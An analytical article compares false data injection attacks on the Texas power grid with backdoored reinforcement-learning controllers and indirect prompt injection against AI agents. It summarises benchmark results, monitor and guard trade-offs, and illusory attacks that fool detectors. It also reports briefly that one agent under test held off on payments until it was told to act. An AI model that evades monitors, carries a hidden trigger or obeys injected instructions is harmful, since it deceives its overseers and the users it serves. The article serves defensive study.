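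They first tried attacks planned with the simple dispatch model of the earlier studies. At peak demand, the most heavily loaded branch was a transformer at 77% of its limit. The simple model predicted that the attacks would overload the transformer, but its actual flow did not change. The real dispatch program enforced more limits, and the false readings did not affect any of the limits that determined its dispatch. Attacks on the other heavily loaded branches failed in a similar way.

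Chu and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knew everything about the control center's software, including the emergency limits, the reserve power rules and how fast each generator could change its output. They say this assumption may be impractical but is useful for finding the worst case. This attacker still caused no overload in normal operation on any of the five most heavily loaded branches, even when the false data could change the apparent demand at each bus by up to 90%. Operators would probably notice a change that large.

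The researchers also targeted 25 branches that a single outage would bring above 90% of their emergency limits. Attacks that changed the apparent demand at each bus by at most 10% succeeded on 8 of the 25, but only if a particular other component also failed. One line appears twice in the paper's list of the eight, with two different outages, so the list covers seven separate lines.

Most of the overloads were no more than 10% above the emergency limit, which the study set 15% above the limit for continuous use. The largest in the list was 11% above the emergency limit, or about 28% above what the line can carry indefinitely. Chu and colleagues point out that a line takes time to heat up and disconnect, which may leave enough time to repair the original fault.

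The attacks also required control of a large part of the grid. In one case, the attacker had to change the estimated state at 250 buses, which required control of the readings across an area of more than 800 buses. The researchers describe this area as almost half the system, and controlling it as extremely hard. A comparable attack had to cover even more of the grid if it kept the changes in apparent demand small. A check on demand at each bus is therefore useful even if it misses the attack, because it forces the attacker to control more meters.

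But 800 buses is not a minimum. The smallest attack in the list changed the estimated state at 90 buses and still produced an 8% overload after an outage. It would also have needed readings from surrounding buses, but the paper does not report how many.

The search also did not always find the best attack. Some attacks with more resources did worse than attacks with fewer, which would be impossible if it had, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that some of its solutions were not optimal. Finding no overload in normal operation is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that an attack cannot cause one on this grid. The 2017 study calculated upper limits on the flow that any attack could cause, and similar limits for the Texas grid would make the conclusion much stronger.

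### A secure display and an insecure grid

Chu and colleagues also compared the real grid after one attack with what the operator would see. The contingency analysis used the false state and showed no line over its limit after any single outage, so the grid appeared to be N-1 reliable. It no longer was, because one outage would have loaded the target line to 112% of its emergency limit (the paper's list gives 111%), and outages would also have broken four other limits.

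By the standard classification, the grid was still in a normal state, but it had gone from secure to insecure. The attack had used up the margin that the N-1 rule provides, so the grid was no longer protected against the next failure. An operator watching for blackouts, overloads or a high residual would have had no reason to act.

The danger depends partly on how long the attack lasts. Chu and colleagues argue that line failures are rare, and that an attacker who could physically cause one could shut down the grid without falsifying any readings. But an attacker who stays hidden can wait for a failure. If the critical component fails once a year on average, it has about a 2% chance of failing during a week-long attack and an 8% chance during a month-long one. The time a line takes to heat up may also help less than usual if false readings keep hiding the overload from the people who would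 have to respond.

An earlier version of the work gives a different impression of the risk. *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) concludes in its abstract that intelligent attacks can cause overloads after an outage on the same Texas grid. The 2020 abstract emphasizes that the attacks are extremely limited. Both descriptions are fair, and a grid operator should take both seriously.

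The 2020 paper suggests that operators encrypt the readings around the most vulnerable branches, or set artificially low limits on those branches so that an attack uses up the extra room first. It also suggests looking for unusual shifts in demand between buses.

### Later studies

The 2021 study by Chu, Pinceti and colleagues supports the main result. They built a more complete simulation of a control center and again found violations only after an outage. Sankar, Kosut and others from the earlier work also took part, so the study is not an independent confirmation.

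*Preventing Outages under Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attack with Secured PMUs* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated attack on a 118-bus power grid. The attacker physically disconnected one line and falsified readings to hide the loss. The resulting dispatch overloaded a second line, which also disconnected, and the failures spread until 82 lines were out of service.

However, their dispatch program only keeps each line within its normal limit. It does not require the grid to survive the loss of another component, so the study does not test the protection that Chu and colleagues examined. The study does show how much may depend on that protection, and why it is not reassuring that an overload requires an outage if the attacker can cause the outage.

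Huang and colleagues propose a defense that leaves some attacks hidden but prevents them from overloading a line until it disconnects. They looked for the smallest number of secure phasor measurement units that would achieve this. On the 118-bus grid, it was 71% lower than the number needed to make every attack on the readings detectable, which is operators' usual aim. The protection does not depend on secrecy, because they assumed an attacker who knew the state of the grid beforehand and the location of every secure unit. But it covers only this kind of outage, and an attack could still raise costs or leave the grid insecure.

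A more direct challenge comes from automatic *load-frequency control*, which the N-1 studies did not include. It adjusts generators to keep the grid's alternating current at the right frequency. *On the Use of Safety Critical Control for Cyber-Physical Security* (2023) considers false data that make this control push the frequency, or its rate of change, far enough to trigger protective relays. The relays then disconnect equipment that should have stayed in service. Spare capacity on the lines does not directly prevent this.

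The paper proposes a controller with built-in safety limits. It restricts actions that would bring the frequency too close to the relay settings, even if the incoming signals call for them. In tests on a detailed simulation platform, the controller reduced the effect of the attacks without interfering with normal recovery from disturbances. Like the N-1 rule, the controller limits what the system will do, so it can help even when no monitor has detected the attack.

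The size of the error in an operator's readings is also a poor measure of physical harm. *Time-Stepped Cyber-Physical Simulation of DoS, DoD, and FDI Attacks* (Tossa, Madrigal and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks over a simulated day on a 14-bus grid. False data caused large differences between the true and reported voltages, but a different attack, which the paper calls denial of data, caused the largest physical disturbance.

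### What has happened in practice

The best-known real case of false readings is the Stuxnet replay attack, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing their speed. Chu, Pinceti and colleagues mistakenly describe its target as the Iranian power grid.

Stuxnet did its damage by sending commands to the equipment, and it used false readings to keep the staff from noticing. In an attack on state estimation, the control center's own response to the false readings does the damage. Stuxnet is therefore good evidence that attackers can deceive operators, but it does not show that misleading a dispatch program can overload a power line.

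The attacks on Ukraine's grid did not need false data of this kind either. In December 2015, attackers remotely switched off substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. According to Huang and colleagues, the attackers also flooded telephone lines with calls and erased servers, making it harder for operators to respond. A second attack a year later cut off about 200 megawatts of demand. Customers lost power immediately in both cases, so neither attack was hidden in the sense of leaving the task score normal.

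There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker causing physical damage by feeding consistent false data to a grid's state estimator. This is some evidence that such attacks are difficult, or that attackers have easier options. For example, an attacker who can open circuit breakers has little need to make a dispatch program overload a line.

The lack of cases is weaker evidence that nobody has tried. An attack that only made a grid insecure would leave no damage unless a component happened to fail. Even then, investigators might at first blame the equipment or the operators. They would have to compare the control center's records with data from independent devices, such as protective relays, to discover that the readings were false.

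### Safety margins in grids and learned controllers

The Texas grid resisted the attacks largely because it had a large safety margin. Learned controllers often have a much smaller one. The best policy under an average-cost limit incurs as much cost as the limit allows. Even the simulated robots that normally had almost no safety cost exceeded their limits after small changes to their observations.

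The dispatch program on the Texas grid also works close to its limits, since it looks for the cheapest settings allowed. But the N-1 limits are well inside the physical ones, so an attack that pushes the grid too far breaks an N-1 limit first, and the lines can still carry the power as long as nothing fails. A robot trained to stay just below the actual speed limit has no such inner limit.

Designers can train a system to obey a stricter limit than the real one, just as a monitor can use a stricter limit to allow for small falsifications. If the real speed limit is 60 and an attacker can make the reported speed 5 too low, a vehicle trained to stay below 54 might report 53 while driving at 58, still within the real limit.

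To create a margin, the designers have to lower the speed at which the cost begins, because lowering the permitted total cost κ would not have the same effect. If the cost rule counts only steps above 60, a policy that always drives at 59 has zero cost and satisfies even κ = 0. With a lower speed threshold, the vehicle completes its task more slowly, just as an N-1 reliable grid sometimes has to use more expensive generators.

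A margin protects the vehicle only if it is larger than the error an attacker can hide. A monitor can limit that error, and the margin then makes the remaining error harmless. In the example, the monitor must reliably catch speed errors above 6 or 7 but can miss smaller ones. An independent speed measurement adds an early warning, because measuring a true speed of 58 shows that something is wrong before the vehicle breaks the real limit.

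No fixed safety margin is enough if an attacker can hide an error of any size. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) studies controllers that use cameras as well as ordinary sensors, including neural networks that turn images directly into steering commands. It gives conditions under which false images and sensor readings can force such a system into an unsafe region without any detector catching the attack. The danger is greater if the system drifts away quickly without control. It is also greater if the controller normally corrects deviations quickly, so better control can make an attack easier to hide.

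Khazraei and colleagues add that the attacker may have to falsify data from sensors besides the camera. Under such an attack, a vehicle in a wider lane would take longer to leave it but would still do so. A position sensor that the attacker cannot access could reveal the drift while the vehicle is still in its lane.

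## Backdoored models and AI agents that still complete their tasks

Most of the attacks described so far falsify the inputs to a working controller. A *backdoor* changes the controller itself. An attacker who can influence its training makes it behave normally until a certain pattern, the *trigger*, appears in its observations, and then do what the attacker wants. A user who downloads a trained model, or pays someone else to train one, may get a backdoored model.

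Attackers want a backdoored model to behave normally without the trigger, so researchers count normal behavior as part of the attack's success. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) reports how often the trigger produces the attacker's chosen action, and it measures stealth by the *benign return*, the total reward in ordinary runs. A buyer should therefore expect a well-made backdoored model to score well in testing, just as a clean one would.

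### Backdoors that raise the safety cost

Backdoors in reinforcement learning followed those in image classifiers. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the reinforcement learning backdoors to a 2020 attack called TrojDRL. Most later attacks try to lower the agent's reward. The first backdoor for safe reinforcement learning appeared in 2024.

Guo and colleagues studied backdoors that raise the safety cost instead. They call a backdoor effective if the trigger pushes the expected cost above both its usual level and the limit. They call it stealthy if the trigger does not lower the reward and the cost stays within the limit when there is no trigger. The 2022 definition for attacks on observations does not include this last condition.

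The simulated robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25. The results are averages for models based on one safe-learning algorithm, in the training setting where backdoor examples were most frequent. The clean models were tested under the same trigger conditions.

| Robot | Model | Reward, no trigger | Reward, trigger | Cost, no trigger | Cost, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
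| Car | Backdoored | 16.59 | 23.58 | 20.75 | 35.8 |
| Car | Clean | 21.6 | 19.89 | 22.6 | 22.58 |
| Point | Backdoored | 21.04 | 24.33 | 22.9 | 55.2 |
| Point | Clean | 22.48 | 22.22 | 28.23 | 31.43 |
| Ant | Backdoored | 32.72 | 54.01 | 22.7 | 41.7 |
| Ant | Clean | 29.04 | 36.17 | 22.21 | 24.62 |

For the simple "point" robot, the clean model exceeded the limit in ordinary runs, while the backdoored model stayed within it. A buyer who tested both models for reward and safety would probably have rejected the clean one. Across all the robots, algorithms and training settings in these tests, 40 of 45 backdoored models met both conditions, some only narrowly.

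Even accurate measurements of safety cost can miss such a backdoor if they stop when testing ends. If they continue, averaging can still hide it. For the point robot, triggered runs could make up about 6% of all runs before the average cost exceeded 25. Individual runs are also hard to interpret, because the trigger raised the reward by 3.3, less than its normal standard deviation of 4.8, and the ordinary cost varied so much that many harmless runs must also have exceeded 25.

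Guo and colleagues say that the defenses they reviewed all address backdoors that lower the reward. A newer defense, *BehaviorGuard* (2026), rightly monitors a model's behavior during use to try to detect when a trigger has taken effect. But its comparison of defenses reports game scores and win rates, so it doesn't show whether the method would detect a robot that still reaches its goal but takes a shortcut through a hazard. Retraining the model is an alternative, but in the same comparison it cut the average Pong score from 16.9 to 7.1.

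### Why agent benchmarks report two results

An *AI agent* here means a language model that acts through software tools, for example by sending email or editing files. It has to read text written by other people, and an attacker may have written some of that text to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Security researchers call this attack *indirect prompt injection*.

AgentDojo, a set of test tasks from 2024, simulates the applications that an agent uses and checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal (*Render Before Reading*, 2026). An agent can do both, either one, or neither. Many later benchmarks score such attacks the same way.

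The attacker's success rate is misleading by itself, because an agent that does nothing is hard to misuse. *Render Before Reading* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default instructions, but the agent often put off payments when the request left out details. The researchers had to tell it to act without asking before the test was very informative.

Guards, programs that screen what an agent reads or does, have the same problem. In *CT0* (2026), one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but the agent then completed only 13 of 32 ordinary tasks, down from 23. With another guard, only 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks.

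Task completion is also a poor sign of whether an attack has worked. On the *INFUSE* (2026) benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 75.0% of tasks under normal conditions and 52.6% under attack, yet only 8.4% of the attacks succeeded. Many of its failures under attack must have come from runs in which the attack did not succeed.

### How often an agent does both

The two rates still don't show how often an agent finishes the user's task and does something unsafe in the same run. If u is the share of runs that complete the task and a is the share in which the attack succeeds, then the share b in which both happen can be anywhere in the range

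$$\max(0,\ u+a-1)\ \le\ b\ \le\ \min(u,a)$$

With both rates at 42%, b could be anything from zero to 42%, so someone has to count the runs.

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use *skills*, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts. In each of its 155 cases, the user's request is harmless, but an attacker has tampered with the skill or the files around it. A program written for that case then checks the agent's output and logs for one specific unsafe result.

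| Agent program and model | Unsafe result, all cases | Tasks fully completed | Unsafe result among completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 66 | 23 (34.8%) |
| Codex, GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 56 | 30 (53.6%) |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 62 | 15 (24.2%) |
| Claude Code, GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 58 | 23 (39.7%) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 61 | 24 (39.3%) |
| Kimi Code CLI, Kimi K2.5 | 49.7% | 48 | 22 (45.8%) |

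For Codex with GPT-5.5, b was about 15%, and about one in three completed tasks had an unsafe result. In five of the nine combinations that Jin and colleagues tested, unsafe results were more common among completed tasks than overall. The counts are small and some of these differences may be due to chance, but a completed task was clearly not dependable evidence of a safe run. For newer models, counting the runs that were both completed and unsafe would be more useful than reporting the two rates separately.

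The task score gave some indication of tampering. On 60 of the cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 fully completed 50.0% of tasks without tampering and 31.7% with it. Failure was therefore about 1.4 times as likely with tampering, but it is too weak a signal to use as an alarm because half of all clean runs also fail.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents on software projects that contained hostile material. When users asked the agents to run a project's tests, the agents completed the task in 68.7% of runs, but the *safe-useful rate*, the share of runs that finish the task without the attack succeeding, was 34.9%. About half of the completed runs were therefore compromised. The compromised share was lower in *CT0*, where a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, completed 43 of 64 tasks under attack, 35 of them securely and 8 while also serving the attacker.

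Attacks on agents usually reduce task performance somewhat. All five attacks in *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) lowered the average completion rate, partly because doing the attacker's task can interfere with the user's. Defenses that keep the agent on its task have the opposite effect. With the defense in *APEX* (2026), agents under attack completed more tasks than undefended ones on five of six benchmarks, and on one of these, completion rose from 41.25% to 75.52%. The speeding car is a more extreme case, because breaking the limit raised its score.

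### Harm inside the task itself

In many older tests, the attacker's goal is unrelated to the user's task. An attack that changes only a detail of the task is harder to spot. For example, a customer in a dispute might claim a larger refund than the shop's order record allows. If the agent accepts the claim, it resolves the dispute as its user asked but pays too much.

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases of this kind and tested them on five models. Without a defense, 17.0% of the attacks succeeded. Restricting which tools the agent could use, and with what inputs, reduced this only to 15.4%, because the harmful action generally used a tool that the task needed anyway. With a defense that finds and removes suspicious text, 2.4% of the attacks that told the agent what to do succeeded, compared with 12.1% of those that made a false claim about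 the current facts. As with the residual test on a grid, false information that looked like ordinary data was harder to catch.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, compared attacks seeking a fixed, unrelated outcome with attacks seeking a nearly right answer. They did not count errors that a model also made without an attack. On language tasks such as summarizing a document, the attacks seeking nearly right answers had a success rate within three attempts that was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher, depending on the model. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist these attacks, the rate was 3.2% for unrelated outcomes and 36.7% for nearly right answers.

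This affects how to interpret the low attack success rates that AI companies publish for newer models. In OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The Decoder reports that no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser test scenarios, and that attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic calls a different model, Mythos 5.1, its most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect attacks. These results are real improvements in the attack success rate, but they don't measure how many completed tasks were also unsafe. The rates might also be higher if the attack's goal were closer to the user's task.

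Users have even less information than a benchmark provides, because they often read only the agent's final reply. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which, for most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tool logs contained the harmful actions, but Dziemian and colleagues say the logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

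These rates are per attempt, so they understate what a persistent attacker can achieve. But participants saw the preceding conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, information that real attackers would rarely have.

### Observations that fit the known dynamics

A dynamic monitor, which checks whether readings over time fit how the system can move, could also protect a learned controller. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated control tasks. Their detector learned the normal dynamics from attack-free runs, then used a cumulative-sum test with a false-alarm rate of about 3% per run.

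Older attacks ignore the system's dynamics. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried "illusory" attacks, which keep the sequence of observations close to what the controller would normally see. They measure closeness with a Kullback-Leibler divergence, as in the work on ε-stealthy attacks. The attacks in the table could make larger changes than those in a second set of tests.

| Task | Situation | Runs flagged | True reward |
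|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No attack | 3.2% | −189 |
| Pendulum | Older attack | 100% | −1,387 |
| Pendulum | Illusory attack | 3.6% | −980 |
| Cart with a pole | No attack | 3.2% | 500 |
| Cart with a pole | Older attack | 100% | 9.3 |
| Cart with a pole | Illusory attack | 3.7% | 11.0 |

The detector worked very well against the older attacks but was almost useless against the illusory ones. Staying consistent made the attack somewhat less effective on the pendulum but barely weakened it on the cart.

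These attacks are in a sense the opposite of a score-preserving attack, because the observations looked right while the reward collapsed. Anyone with an independent measurement of the pole's angle would have noticed the failure at once, but Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the controller has no such measurement and has to infer its reward from the same observations.

People did no better than the detector. Ten participants watched videos of the two tasks and said whether each system behaved like the one in an introductory video. They recognized the older attacks with high accuracy but were about as suspicious of illusory attacks as of normal runs. With only ten people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers conclude that better software may not be enough and that designers should also protect the sensors and their connections.

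Later work supports the emphasis on protected data. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that false images perfectly consistent with the preceding ones are hard to detect without access to the true state. It says they become detectable if they differ greatly from the true state and the controller has some independent knowledge of that state.

The reference model for the check can also be a weakness. When nobody has equations for the surroundings, a controller can use a *world model*, a neural network that learns to predict what will happen next. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) tested four world models and found that altered observations could mislead all four about the current state. In three, an attack could also distort the predicted motion. The fourth was largely immune to this because its motion predictor receives no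 observations directly. A known physical law is a safer reference than a prediction that depends on the suspect data, because an attacker who alters a meter reading cannot change the law that relates voltage angles to power flows.

### A power grid and an AI agent compared

| What the monitor needs | Power grid | Robot with a learned controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known physical model | Yes, from the lines and their layout | Often, for its own motion | No, apart from fixed rules in some software |
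| Calibrated noise | Yes, for each meter | Usually possible | No |
| Redundant sensors | Yes, in most places | Depends on the design | Sometimes, as separate records |
| Measured false-alarm rate | Yes, chosen in advance | Yes, from normal runs | Possible, but only for the tasks tested |

No equation predicts what a legitimate email will contain. An agent can check that an invoice adds up or that an account exists, which is closer to the grid's consistency checks, but a false invoice can also add up. For most of what an agent reads, the closest substitute for a physical model is using another language model to flag suspicious text.

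A less obvious problem is that invoice errors have no general distribution from which to set an alarm threshold, whereas grid operators can use their meters' known errors. Honest suppliers also make mistakes in their invoices, so it is hard to tell whether a wrong figure is a mistake or an attack.

Redundancy offers the most hope. In the cases of Zhang and colleagues, the user's request named the source that should settle each decision, such as the order record for a refund, and the agent could consult it. The attacks still worked about one time in six. The agents could disregard a correct source, much as estimation software can discard a correct reading from a protected meter. CaMeL, one of the defenses in the study, instead tracks where each value came from and accepts important ones, such as a payment amount, only from trusted fields. Grid software that never discards a protected meter's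 reading works similarly, and both are vulnerable if the trusted source is wrong.

Anyone can estimate a guard's false-alarm rate by running it on harmless tasks, but the number of tasks is often small. A guard that blocks none of 32 harmless tasks could still have a true false-alarm rate of 9%. The rate is easier to estimate in a control center, which produces thousands of state estimates a day from equipment that behaves much the same from one day to the next. An agent's next task may be unlike any in the test. Misjudging the rate matters because a defense can also hinder legitimate work. When Jin and colleagues gave Codex extra safety instructions, successful attacks fell from 25 to 18 out of 60, but fully completed tasks also fell from 20 to 15.

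Grid operators have to estimate the grid's state, but software can keep an exact record of every payment, message and file change an AI agent makes. If the attacker cannot alter that record, it contains what is needed to measure the true safety cost without any sensor. However, there is still no general rule for which actions count as unsafe. Jin and colleagues needed a separate check for each of their 155 cases, and they knew in advance what each attack was trying to do. GPT-5.5 judged the same runs without seeing the checks' results and agreed with them in 93% to 94% of cases, so a model may be able to do some of this checking. But it had a description of the unsafe behavior to look for, which a monitor in ordinary use would not have.
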